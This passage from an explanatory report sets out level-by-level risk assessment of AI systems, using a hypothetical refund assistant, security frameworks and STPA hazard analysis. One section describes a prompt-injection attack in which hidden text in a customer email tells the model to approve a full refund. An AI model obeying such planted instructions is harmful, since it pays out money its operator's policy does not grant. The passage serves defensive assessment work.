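# Assessing the risk of an AI system level by level, from workflow to hardware

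## What an AI system is made of, and why its risk is assessed at several levels

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a machine-based system that takes input from its surroundings, such as an email or a camera image, and infers an output that affects them, such as a reply, a forecast or a payment. The AI model is the part that does the inferring. In most current systems, the model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers (the weights) and a fixed scheme for combining them with the input. Developers set the weights by training, in which a computer adjusts them over a great many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones.

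Assessing the risk of such a system means finding out what harm it could do, how likely that harm is, and which measures would reduce it. A model by itself only turns numbers into other numbers. Harm arises when somebody connects it to an inbox or a bank account, when a person acts on its output, or when an attacker reaches the machine it runs on. An assessor therefore needs to look beyond the model, but looking only at the business process would miss a flaw in a software library that lets an attacker in. To catch both kinds of problem, the assessor needs to describe the same system several times, at different levels, and check how the descriptions relate to one another.

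### The model and the system around it

People, including lawmakers, use "model" and "system" loosely. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models and related terms, and many of those 43 explained a model merely as the core of a system. They propose defining a model as trained parameters (the weights) and the architecture needed to compute with them. Under their proposal, a system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these to any other components.

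Under the proposal, an assessor can test any part by asking whether it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. Weights meet both conditions. A system prompt, the standing text that an operator puts in front of every request to tell the model its job, fails the test because text is not a parameter. Temperature, a setting for how much chance enters into the choice of each next word, also fails. A database that the system searches while it runs belongs to the system, whereas Sun and colleagues count training data within the scope of the model because those data shaped the weights. Some filters on inputs and outputs, such as learned classifiers, pass the test, while others, such as lists of forbidden words, fail because they contain nothing trained.

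Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on examples from one use. It changes the model's weights or adds a small set of new ones, and the result is part of the model. Under recital 97 of the EU AI Act, models are essential components of AI systems but not systems on their own, and a developer can fine-tune an existing model into a new one.

A document's title is a poor guide to whether the assessment covered only the model or the wider system. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and moved to "System Cards" with GPT-4, but Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filtering in the product around the model.

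### A refund assistant

In a hypothetical example, a retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month by email. Its refund assistant, an AI system, reads each email, looks up the order and drafts a decision. A clerk reviews the draft and approves it. A payment tool, which is ordinary software, then sends the money, up to $200 per refund.

The retailer started with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for others to download, and fine-tuned it on its clerks' past refund decisions. The model runs on rented GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic for neural networks. The order records, the clerk's screen, the payment tool and the rented machines are parts of the system but not of the model.

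### Risk, attacks and controls

In *Framing Risk* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences are. The document is part of a framework that NIST is now revising. Small overpayments every day and the theft of the whole customer database once in a decade are both risks, and the retailer has to consider both likelihood and consequence to decide which to spend money on first.

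Both halves depend on things outside the model. In *EAM Diagrams*, a proposal for describing AI systems to risk assessors, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and Zillner give the example of driverless trains. Doors along the platform edge drastically reduce the danger that a train will hit somebody, so an assessor has to know whether a station has them, even though the train's software may be the same either way. More generally, they say that many risks start in the model, but that their impact and the possible remedies need to be judged in the whole system.

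A platform door is a control, a measure that makes a failure less likely or its consequences smaller. The refund assistant has at least two controls. The clerk makes it less likely that a wrong draft becomes a payment, and the ceiling limits how much any one wrong payment can cost.

Some failures are accidental, and others are caused by attackers. For the second kind, security engineers use the term *attack surface*. NIST's glossary defines it as all the points on the boundary of a system, or of a single element in it, where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Every level of description therefore has its own attack surface. The University of Wisconsin's *Glossary* of software security terms adds a useful counterpart, the impact surface, which is all the final actions an attacker can bring about. In the example, the inbox is part of the attack surface and the payment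 is part of the impact surface. The retailer can enlarge either without changing the other. Letting the assistant open attachments gives attackers a new way in, even if the payment ceiling stays the same. Raising the ceiling adds no way in but lets a successful attack take more money.

Prompt injection is an attack specific to systems built on language models. An attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a customer's email might include an instruction, in white text on a white background, to approve a full refund whatever the order record shows. The model receives the system prompt, the email and the order record as one continuous text, with no reliable separation between the instructions it should follow and the content it should only read.

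The damage from such an attack depends on which actions the model can trigger. An agent is an AI system whose model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. The refund assistant is an agent with narrow powers, since its model can look up an order but cannot release a payment without the clerk. The European Commission notes that "agent" has no legal definition and that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system.

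### What a level of abstraction is

Abstraction means deliberately leaving out details, and nobody could build a large system without it. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) notes that computer science students learn from the start to treat a system as a black box, defined by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. For example, a programmer writing the refund assistant's payment tool does not need to know how a processor adds.

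A level of abstraction is one such way of describing a system, with its own vocabulary. The classic account is *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who worked from recordings of people reasoning aloud as they repaired computers or ran process plants. These people moved among five kinds of description. The top level is functional purpose, or what the system is for. The second is abstract function, the flow of mass, energy or information. The third is generalised functions, which are standard processes such as a control loop or heat transfer. The fourth is physical functions, the electrical, mechanical or chemical workings of particular equipment. The bottom level is physical form, or what the parts look like and where they are.

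Moving up the levels removes detail, but Rasmussen argues that it also adds the principles by which the parts below work together, which come from the system's purpose. A purpose can be realised by many physical arrangements, each of which can serve many purposes. The rented GPUs could also run a program that writes poems. Inspecting them cannot reveal that a certain payment was a mistake, because an event counts as a fault only by comparison with what somebody intended. Assessors therefore look to higher levels for the reasons a system should work a certain way, and to lower levels for the causes of its failures. For example, an assessor needs the retailer's policy to learn that a refund was wrong, but may have to go down to a bad training example or a faulty memory chip to learn why the assistant proposed it.

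Rasmussen also quotes an operator at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, on how he misjudged the accident there. The operator took a high gauge reading to mean excess water because he interpreted it using an emergency procedure written for the accidents the designers had expected. He told Congress that hardly any of the plant's measurements directly showed what was happening in the system. A test score for an AI model is indirect in much the same way, because an assessor can use it to judge the whole system only by making assumptions about the rest of that system.

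The hierarchy has since been applied in other fields. Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt (1990), in *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis*, built a wider framework on studies in hospitals, libraries and factories, and *Rasmussen's legacy* (2017) describes how the hierarchy has been used to write engineering requirements. *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* finds methodological and conceptual problems in it, chiefly that the levels and the relations between them are vaguely defined. This criticism is fair, and it is a reason not to treat any particular number of levels as the correct one; Schnitzer and colleagues use only three.

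### Seven levels for an AI system

Seven levels give an assessor enough places to look for risk in current AI systems. They are ordered from purpose to physical things, as in Rasmussen's hierarchy. The last two columns of the table separate the two ways a design choice can increase risk.

| Level | What it describes | A typical weakness | A choice that enlarges the attack surface | A choice that enlarges the consequence |
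|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | The task, its steps and the people who depend on the result | No step for reversing a wrong decision | Taking requests from anyone with an email address | Paying at once, with no waiting period |
| Human interaction | What people see of the output and what they do with it | Clerks approve drafts without reading the email | Showing clerks live links from a customer's message | Letting one click approve a whole batch |
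| Architecture | The connections among model, data and tools | Internal tools trust any command the model generates | Letting the model fetch pages from the open web | Giving the payment tool no ceiling |
| Model | The weights and the function they compute | The model obeys instructions hidden in its input | Picking a model that also accepts images and sound | Picking a model with dangerous skills that the task does not need |
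| Adaptation | Fine-tuning, system prompt and settings | Past mistakes among the training examples | Fine-tuning on text that strangers wrote | Putting a password in the system prompt |
| Code | The software that runs the model and moves its data | Output goes to other programs without a check | Installing packages that nobody has reviewed | Running the service with administrator's rights |
| Firmware and hardware | Processors, memory and the built-in software that controls them | Old firmware with a known flaw | Sharing a rented machine with strangers | Putting every service on one machine, so that one fault stops them all |

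*How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk*, a short guide from the American research institute RAND, is the source for several of the weaknesses: tools that trust commands from a model, outputs that pass into other systems without validation, and retrieval from the open web. RAND also holds that most real-world failures begin in the "glue code" that joins the parts, rather than in the model. It gives no counts for this, so an assessor should treat it as experienced opinion, but it is still a good reason not to spend the whole budget on the model (the fourth row).

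The levels are ways of describing a system, so the same thing can appear at more than one level. The refund assistant's fine-tuned weights belong to the model level when we ask how they respond to a given email, and to the adaptation level when we ask which old decisions the retailer trained them on. People are harder to place. Rasmussen gave them a separate hierarchy, from values and intentions down to anatomy. This report includes them at the workflow level, as holders of a role, and at the human interaction level, as readers who get tired.

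### Why a finding at one level need not hold at another

Sun and colleagues recount two legal cases that show the gap from opposite sides. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the model could already write such text and that their app merely exposed the ability. The court looked instead at how they had altered system prompts, loosened safety constraints and designed the conversation to draw out explicit exchanges. An assessment of the model alone would not have described the app.

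Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its underlying model, and let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. The disclosures changed the service, but the personal data may well have remained in the model's weights.

Selbst and colleagues explain why such gaps arise so easily. Writing about fairness in machine learning, they named five "abstraction traps", mistakes people make when they consider the technology apart from its social setting. The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system over which a requirement must hold. Their example is a tool that scores defendants before trial. Its makers may guarantee that, at certain thresholds, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. But a judge makes the decision. If she follows the score only some of the time, the guarantee weakens, and if she departs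 from it more in some types of case than in others, it may be meaningless. The same problem arises with the refund assistant because a clerk makes the final decision, so a low error rate in its drafts does not guarantee a low error rate in the payments customers receive.

The portability trap is to use a tool in a setting it does not fit. Selbst and colleagues warn that even two courts may differ too much to share one, and the retailer would have the same problem if it used an assistant trained on one country's refund decisions in a country with different consumer law. The formalism trap is to mistake a formula for the thing it represents. Agreement with past decisions is easy to measure, but by that measure a clerk's old injustice is a correct answer. The ripple effect trap is to overlook how people change their behaviour in response to a new technology. Judges may defer to a score that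 looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion. Clerks may stop reading emails once the drafts are usually right, and the control that the assessor examined in the first month would then be gone by the sixth.

This argument rests on examples, doesn't measure how often each trap occurs, and was made about fairness, not security. How well it carries over depends on the claim. An engineer can establish that a memory chip is flawed without knowing who uses the machine, but not whether the flaw matters. The argument applies nearly in full to claims about outcomes, such as "safe" or "accurate enough" (researchers dispute whether safety can be a property of a model at all). NIST's *Map*, a guide to the early stage of risk management, similarly notes that highly accurate systems can cause harm, and that risks emerge from the interplay of technical decisions with how people use a system, who operates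 it and where.

No assessor can describe everything, and Selbst and colleagues concede that drawing the boundary around the entire network of people and things would lose the benefits of abstraction. They advise including at least one social element with the technical ones, and stating where the boundary runs. Their fifth trap, solutionism, is failing to see that the best answer may involve no new technology. An assessor who starts with the workflow can still ask whether a web form and a fixed rule would settle most of the retailer's refunds, a question that never comes up for someone who starts with the model and works outwards.

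## Setting the scope: drawing the system and finding out who controls each part

An assessor who tried to follow all the published advice on AI would never have time to assess the refund assistant. In *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) build on earlier work at CSET, their research centre at Georgetown University, which collected 7,741 recommendations from 52 guidance documents and condensed them to 258. Even 258 is too many for most organisations, and many of the recommendations will not apply. The assessor chooses which to use by scoping the assessment. She names the decision it serves, fixes the system's boundary, draws the parts and the flows between them, lists the parts, and records who controls each level and who can look inside it.

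### The decision and the boundary

Suppose the retailer's managers want the payment tool to release refunds under, say, $50 without a clerk's approval. The assessor needs to know how often drafts for small claims are wrong, how soon fraudsters would notice the change, and whether the retailer could get the money back. If the managers are instead deciding whether to renew the contract for the rented GPUs, most of those questions are irrelevant and the cloud company's security matters more. A request to "assess the AI" doesn't identify the decision, so the assessor should send it back and ask who will decide, between which options, and what finding would change their mind.

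Someone must also be responsible for residual risk, which *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, defines as the risk that remains after security measures. According to the framework, an organisation must accept, transfer or ignore this risk, or manage it by other means, such as insurance. The framework also advises organisations to reconsider how much AI risk they will tolerate while they are still preparing. The retailer might tolerate $3,000 a month in wrong refunds but no leaks of customers' addresses (these limits are again assumptions). Once the limits are written down, the assessor knows where a rough estimate is enough.

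The assessor next sets the system's boundary. A workable rule is to include a part if a change in it could alter the harm and the decision-makers can do something about that part. If a part meets only the first condition, the assessor leaves it outside but writes down what she assumes about it. The retailer's bank is outside, and she assumes that it carries out payment orders exactly as it receives them. The inbox, the order records and the clerks are inside.

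NIST's draft security guidance, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), covers AI systems, their supply chains, and the other systems and data they rely on. By that broad standard, the clerks' old decisions and the developer that published the weights are both in scope, although neither is involved when an email arrives.

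Written assumptions are useful because someone can check them. In an outline of planned security guidance for AI, NIST (2026) assumes that the reader already has a cybersecurity programme and has put in place the "moderate" set of controls, the middle of the three sets that US federal agencies use. An agency has probably done this, but a retailer with two IT staff may not have, and guidance that starts where those controls end would then leave out most of the retailer's work.

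### Drawing the parts and the flows

The drawing needs a box for each component and an arrow for each flow of data or commands, labelled with what moves along it. The assessor notes next to each box who can write to that component. She then marks the trust boundaries, the places where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one.

The refund assistant's main path runs from the inbox through the model and the clerk to the payment tool and the bank. The customer's email crosses a trust boundary when it enters the inbox. The draft crosses another when it appears on the clerk's screen, because text influenced by a stranger reaches a person who can release money.

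Many drawings show only the path of a single request. Flows that run once a quarter are easier to forget. NIST's outline covers training, deployment and maintenance, and gives the example of a hiring model that the employer updates after successful and unsuccessful interviews. The refund assistant has a similar loop if we assume that the retailer fine-tunes it every quarter on the latest decisions. Fraudulent claims that the clerks approve in spring would then become training data in summer. The drawing also needs arrows for software updates, downloads of weights, logs and the administrator's remote access.

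The quarterly loop also affects secrecy, though less obviously. According to Kressel and colleagues, a model that runs locally and does not change while it handles sensitive information cannot leak that information later as a result. If the model does change afterwards, its owner must assume that it now contains the information and treat it as sensitive too. So if the drawing has an arrow from customers' emails to fine-tuning, the file of weights must be treated as confidential. If a programmer keeps a copy on a poorly protected test machine, the drawing will show customer data flowing to a place where nobody meant to put it, which a plain list of parts would not reveal.

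The assessor also needs to trace what each tool connects to. Google's *SAIF risk map components*, a guide to the company's Secure AI Framework, points out that a tool may fetch outside data or call another model, so each tool can bring a chain of further risks. Even the assistant's order lookup can carry risk, depending on who else writes to the order database. If couriers can add free-text delivery notes, the couriers belong in the drawing.

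### Listing the parts

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, anyone with the list can check whether the program contains that library. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners revised the recommended contents of these lists in July 2026, in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. Two months earlier, cybersecurity agencies of the G7 (2026), led by Italy and Germany, had published a counterpart for AI.

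The G7 agencies sort the entries into seven clusters, which TechInformed lists as metadata about the document, system-level properties, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. None of the clusters is mandatory, and the infrastructure cluster can link to a separate bill of materials for hardware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The list can therefore cover the system from its architecture down to its chips. It has no cluster for the people who act on the output, so the assessor has to add the clerks, their supervisor and the refund policy herself.

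The refund assistant's list would name the downloaded model, the fine-tuned weights, the past decisions used as examples, the system prompt, the temperature setting, the software packages, and the GPUs with their firmware. Each entry needs a version or date. NIST's outline warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. The warning concerns predictive models, but it also holds for language models, where a small edit to the system prompt can have the same effect.

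Many bills of materials are poor evidence, however. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined 97,940 software-generated bills of materials for models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The files were valid in form, but their AI-specific documentation was incomplete, especially on limitations, intended use and the assessment of safety risks. *ES-Trace* (2026) helps explain these gaps by reporting that existing generators commonly take their entries from model cards, which publishers write to describe their own models. Such a generator copies the publisher's claims and can't supply what the publisher left out, but its file may still look like the result of an inspection.

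These findings are about automatically generated lists for publicly shared models. A supplier that writes a list by hand for a paying customer may do better, but the assessor should still check a sample of entries against the running system. She can check the weights by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, and comparing it with the one the developer published. She can check the packages by comparing what is installed on the server with the list.

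### Who controls each level, and who can inspect it

The same refund assistant could run on a hosted model, which stays on its provider's computers. The retailer would send it requests through an API (application programming interface), a connection that lets one program use another. At the other extreme, a manufacturer may build a model into a device, such as a scanner that photographs returned goods and grades the damage. The table compares both arrangements with the retailer's actual one, which is in the middle column. The entries describe typical cases, and a contract can change any of them.

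| Level | Hosted model reached through an API | Open-weight model on rented hardware (the refund assistant) | Model embedded in a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Retailer controls and can inspect | Retailer controls and can inspect | Buyer decides what to use the device for |
| Human interaction | Retailer controls and can inspect | Retailer controls and can inspect | Maker designs the display; buyer trains and observes the staff |
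| Architecture | Retailer controls its own data and tools; provider controls filters and logs around the model, mostly out of sight | Retailer controls and can inspect the connections it builds; cloud company runs the network beneath | Maker fixes the design; buyer may control only the network connection |
| Model | Provider controls and may replace it; retailer can only send inputs and read outputs | Retailer holds the weights and can freeze or test them; the developer alone may know the training data | Maker controls; buyer can test only through the device |
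| Adaptation | Retailer writes the system prompt; provider may limit settings and add its own instructions | Retailer controls and can inspect | Maker controls; buyer may have a few settings |
| Code | Retailer controls its own program; provider controls the code that runs the model | Retailer chooses, updates and can inspect most of it | Maker controls; buyer may see only a version number |
| Firmware and hardware | Provider or its cloud company controls; retailer sees nothing | Cloud company controls; retailer chooses the type of machine and sees little else | Maker controls the firmware; buyer holds the device and could open it, as could a thief |

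Controlling more of a system takes more work. Google notes that customers who store or serve models themselves should consider the same storage and serving risks as a model's creator. If the retailer moved from the hosted model to the open-weight one, it could prevent sudden changes to the model, but it would also have to protect the weights and maintain a server.

An organisation may control a part of the system without being able to examine it. The retailer can copy, retrain or delete its model's weights, yet Kressel and colleagues call models "essentially opaque" and say that organisations which acquire one have little or no means of determining the risk of running it. The assessor should therefore record the power to change a part separately from the ability to examine it.

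"Retailer" is also too vague for the working version of this table, which needs a person or team in each cell. Crichton and colleagues similarly match each of their steps to the teams likely to carry it out. If the customer service manager edits the system prompt, an analyst does the fine-tuning and an outside contractor updates the packages, the assessor has three people to interview. If nobody knows who may change the system prompt, she records that as her first finding.

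### Levels the assessor cannot inspect

In the middle column, the assessor will probably never see the base model's training data or the firmware of the rented machines. Leaving those rows blank would be a mistake, because a later reader will take a blank to mean that she found no problem.

She can start by asking whoever controls the level for evidence, such as an independent audit, test results or a contractual promise to report incidents. The law obliges some suppliers to provide documentation. Each piece of evidence has its own scope and date. For example, an audit of the cloud company's offices and passwords gives little evidence of whether two customers sharing a GPU can read each other's data. NIST's outline assumes that threat modelling, the systematic search for ways to attack a system, is consistent whether an organisation develops its AI itself or buys it from a vendor. A customer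 of a hosted model can check that assumption with the vendor.

She can learn more by sending the hosted model the same 200 refund emails every week and checking whether the answers change. This will catch many replacements of the model, but not one that behaves differently only on kinds of email missing from the set.

When there is little evidence about a hidden level, the assessor can assume it has already failed and trace the harm on the drawing. An attacker who controlled the rented machine could read customers' emails, copy the weights and write any draft he liked. If the payment tool runs on another machine and accepts approvals only from the clerks' accounts, he would still have to deceive a clerk to send money. If the tool's password is on the rented machine, he could send money without a clerk's help. The retailer can move that password without knowing anything about the firmware.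 The assessor lists any remaining risk in the findings as unknown and names the manager who accepts it.

### How published frameworks divide a system

An assessor usually starts from an existing framework, and her choice of framework will influence which parts of the system she draws. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) has four groups of components: data, infrastructure, model and application. It counts the filters on inputs and outputs as components, which helps the assessor remember to look for them. Its text on infrastructure mentions secure hardware, but the components it lists there are code, training, storage and serving, with no entry for a processor or its firmware.

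SAFE-AI also has four elements: the environment (infrastructure, network, computing and storage), the platform (the application, the AI software and the operating system), the model, and the data used for training and tuning. Kressel and colleagues present these as a comprehensive set and require every risk to be addressed in at least one of them. Yet they also reproduce a list of AI risks from NIST that includes people's over-reliance on a system. A clerk approving drafts without reading them is an example of this risk, which doesn't fit naturally into any of the four elements. SAFE-AI was written for security specialists and explicitly excludes fairness and reliability, so this limit may be reasonable for its purpose, but it would be a bad one for the retailer.

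The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published MAESTRO in 2025 for systems made of agents. Its seven layers are foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where agents interact with users and one another. The 2023 multilayer framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sorts advice into layers rather than parts of the system. Ordinary cybersecurity is at the bottom, measures specific to AI are above it, and measures for particular sectors, such as energy or health, are on top.

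NIST's planned guidance is organized by type of use. It consists of control overlays, each a set of security and privacy controls selected from NIST's general catalogue (Special Publication 800-53) and adapted to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers.

| Framework | Divides by | Brings out | Misses or leaves thin |
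|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | Seven layers of an agent system | Agents' dealings with one another; monitoring as a subject of its own | The business process; separate treatment of firmware |
| SAIF | Data, infrastructure, model, application | Filters; chains of tools; risks of storing and serving a model | The people who act on the output; processors and firmware |
| SAFE-AI | Environment, platform, model, data | How the same control differs from one element to another | Workflow and people; harm without a security failure |
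| ENISA's framework | General, AI-specific and sector-specific measures | What ordinary security already covers; the needs of a sector | A picture of how one system's parts connect |
| NIST's overlays | Type of use | What a given kind of user should put in place, and at which stage | Where in the system a fault begins; systems of mixed type |

The refund assistant fits more than one system type. It generates text and acts as an agent with narrow powers, and the retailer has fine-tuned it. NIST sensibly expects organisations to combine overlays, but the retailer would then have to reconcile two or three lists. Crichton and colleagues include a level for the organisation's operations alongside data, model and system, and the clerks fit there.

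Assessors can take questions from any of these divisions, as long as they record the answers on their own drawing and then look for boxes that the questions don't cover. For most of these frameworks, the boxes with the fewest answers will be the workflow and the people at the top and the firmware at the bottom.

### Where NIST's guidance stands

A retailer that wants to follow the overlays will have to wait. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January 2026 outline, NIST moved the date for the general and predictive AI volumes to the third quarter of that fiscal year (April to June 2026) and planned final versions of the whole series for 2027. On 2 December 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still offered only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January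 outline, with no full draft.

The outline works through 11 controls as examples and names nearly 50 more as candidates. It covers predictive AI, so the retailer, whose model writes text, cannot adopt it as it is. The overlays will be voluntary. Until they appear, SAFE-AI is a practical substitute. It draws on the same catalogue, and MITRE wrote it because NIST had not yet published guidance of this kind.

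NIST renamed the project from "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" to "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems" on 20 October 2026, because an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that the order gives the new term the meaning that US law already gives to "artificial intelligence", so the project still covers existing AI systems and not only hypothetical machines that surpass people. NIST has left earlier documents unaltered, so an assessor has to search under both names.

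The Cyber AI Profile has become the Cyber SI Profile in the same way. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a set of outcomes that any security programme should achieve, to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The preliminary draft of December 2025 ranked the outcomes by priority. After NIST received more than 1,400 comments, its *Discussion Essay* (2026) proposed dropping the ranking, partly because priorities differ between, say, a hospital and a shop. NIST had planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but in mid-November its *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

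Dropping the ranking is probably right for a document with so many kinds of reader, but it leaves the assessor with the hardest part of the work, judging which outcomes matter most for her decision.

### Working down from harms or up from vulnerabilities

One way to set those priorities is to begin with a harm and work down. Suppose the retailer pays $200 to someone who bought nothing. For that to happen, the payment tool must have received an approval, either from a clerk or from somebody using a clerk's account. If a clerk approved it, she may have seen a false draft, or a correct one that she misread. The draft may have been false because of the email, the order record or the model. Each answer leads to another box in the drawing, often at a lower level. (System-theoretic process analysis is a formal method of this kind.)

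The other way is to begin with known weaknesses and work up. NIST's outline maps the attacks in a NIST catalogue to controls, identifies the controls it assumes an organisation already has, and tailors the selection to the use. SAFE-AI starts from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which draws on real incidents and researchers' demonstrations.

When working up, the assessor doesn't have to think of everything herself. A flaw in a software package might let a stranger use the rented GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, which no manager would have mentioned when asked about the dangers of a refund system. But a catalogue of attacks won't lead her to the tired clerk, because that case involves no attack. It also gives her a long list in which a flaw that can empty the refund budget may appear next to one that can only slow the server down.

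Working down ranks the harms by importance and can find failures in which every part worked as its designer intended. But it depends on the harms people thought of at the start. An assessor in a hurry may also stop at the first plausible cause, usually the model, and never check the package or the firmware.

For most assessments, it is better to work down from the harms first and then up from the catalogues of vulnerabilities. The decision concerns harms, and money for the assessment is limited, so the harms should determine which parts the assessor inspects closely. The catalogues then serve as a check. If a serious vulnerability leads to no harm on the list, either it matters less than it seemed or the list is missing a harm. If no path leads to a harm, the assessor should question her drawing before concluding that the harm cannot happen. Using both methods costs more than using either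 alone, so a small retailer may reasonably run the catalogues only against the parts that could lead to its worst two or three harms.

### Recognising a scope that covers only the model

People who commission an assessment, or buy a product that comes with one, often have to judge its scope from the finished document. The quickest check is to imagine changing something outside the model and see whether any finding would change. For example, the refund ceiling could rise from $200 to $20,000, the clerk could be removed, or the assistant could gain access to the open web. If none of these changes would affect the findings, the assessor studied only the model.

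A document about the model alone also tends to describe harms as outputs, such as "incorrect or offensive text", whereas an assessment of the system would describe events, such as a payment to the wrong person. The evidence in a model-only document consists of test scores and attempts to provoke the model with hostile prompts. The remedies are more training or a stricter filter, and none are assigned to other departments, such as finance. Any diagram shows a box called "AI" with one arrow in and one arrow out.

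Such a document can still be good work. A developer that publishes weights cannot know about the retailer's clerks or refund ceiling, so tests of the model may be all it can honestly offer. The retailer can use them as evidence for one row of its own table, after checking that the developer tested the same version and that nobody has fine-tuned it since. Somebody has fine-tuned the retailer's model, so even that row needs new tests.

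## Assessing the workflow: what the system is for and what harm its actions can do

An assessor can find most of the harms a refund system could cause before she knows which model it runs on. She needs to know what the retailer wants from its refunds, who would suffer if they went wrong, and which actions the system can take. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that safety engineers use for aircraft and vehicles, organises this search into four steps. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, treat safety as a matter of control. In their view, accidents happen when nothing keeps a system's behaviour within limits, and this can occur even when no part has broken. For example, a clerk may apply the refund policy correctly and the payment tool may carry out the order as given, but the retailer pays twice because the customer's bank had already reversed the charge.

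### Losses and hazards

In STPA, a loss means losing something that stakeholders value and are not willing to lose. The assessor lists the stakeholders, asks what each of them values and turns each answer into a loss. For example, the retailer could lose money, and customers could lose their privacy or money that the retailer owes them. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to mention system parts or causes at this stage. "Money lost through model error" would be a bad entry, because a dishonest clerk can cause the same loss.

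A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are at their worst. The handbook's example is a nuclear power plant, whose engineers cannot control the wind but can control the release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. The retailer likewise cannot control whether a stranger returns money sent to him by mistake. It can control whether the money goes out. Three hazards will do for the refund assistant, if we assume a legal deadline of 14 days for refunds:

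- H1: the retailer has paid money that its policy does not grant.
- H2: a customer is still waiting, after 14 days, for money that the policy does grant.
- H3: somebody has received another customer's personal data.

Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping the hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in any of them, because the list is meant to define what unsafe means. The assessor then inverts each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the retailer pays only what its policy grants". The constraint doesn't specify a technology, so the choice between a language model and a simple web form stays open.

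### Who controls whom

In the second step the assessor draws the control structure, which shows authority rather than the data flows drawn in the scoping stage. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends control actions down to whatever it controls and receives feedback from it. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its picture of the state of the thing it controls. In the refund system, the customer service manager sets the policy for the clerks, the clerks approve or reject refunds, and the payment tool instructs the bank.

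The AI model is harder to place in the drawing. Formally, it only advises the clerks. But *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) points out that a medical warning system becomes a controller if the hospital requires its physicians to follow it. Similarly, if the retailer gives its clerks 20 seconds per draft and makes them justify every disagreement with the model, the model belongs above the clerks.

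An arrow in this drawing means only that somebody can give an instruction or send a report, and the analysis doesn't assume anyone obeys. Even so, the drawing alone can reveal a fault. Suppose complaints about refunds go to a separate team, and the finance department sees only monthly totals. The clerks then decide on thousands of payments without learning which of their decisions were wrong.

### Four ways in which "pay refund" can go wrong

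The third step is to identify the circumstances in which each control action would lead to a hazard. There are four ways this can happen: the controller doesn't give the action when it should, gives it when it shouldn't (or gives it wrongly), gives it at the wrong time, or lets it run for too long or too short a time. The circumstances matter because an action that was always dangerous would not be in the design. The table applies all four to paying a refund.

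| Kind | When "pay refund" leads to a hazard | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The system does not pay although the customer has returned the goods and the policy grants a refund | H2 |
| Given wrongly | The system pays when the customer bought nothing, pays more than the price, or pays into a stranger's account | H1 |
| Mistimed | The system pays before the warehouse has opened the parcel, or after the customer's bank has reversed the charge | H1 |
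| | The system pays after the 14 days have passed | H2 |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply to a single payment. During a product recall, the retailer leaves automatic refunds switched on after the recall ends | H1 |
| | During a recall, the retailer switches automatic refunds off while customers are still sending the product back | H2 |

Duration matters only for actions that continue over time, so it doesn't apply to a single payment. The assessor should still look for a related action that does continue, such as the automatic refunds during a recall, which she might otherwise have missed.

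Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete. Even if they are right, the assessor's table can still be incomplete, because she has to think of the circumstances herself. An assessor who has never worked in a warehouse, for example, may not know that customers sometimes return empty boxes.

The method also requires her to list an action even if a safeguard already exists, so "pays when the customer bought nothing" stays on the list even though a clerk approves the refunds. This is useful if the managers later ask whether refunds under $50 could go out without approval, because the list already contains what the clerks had been preventing.

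There is also a trade-off between H1 and H2. An assistant that rejected every claim would never cause H1, and it would get a perfect score on a test that counted only wrong payments.

### The scenarios behind an unsafe action

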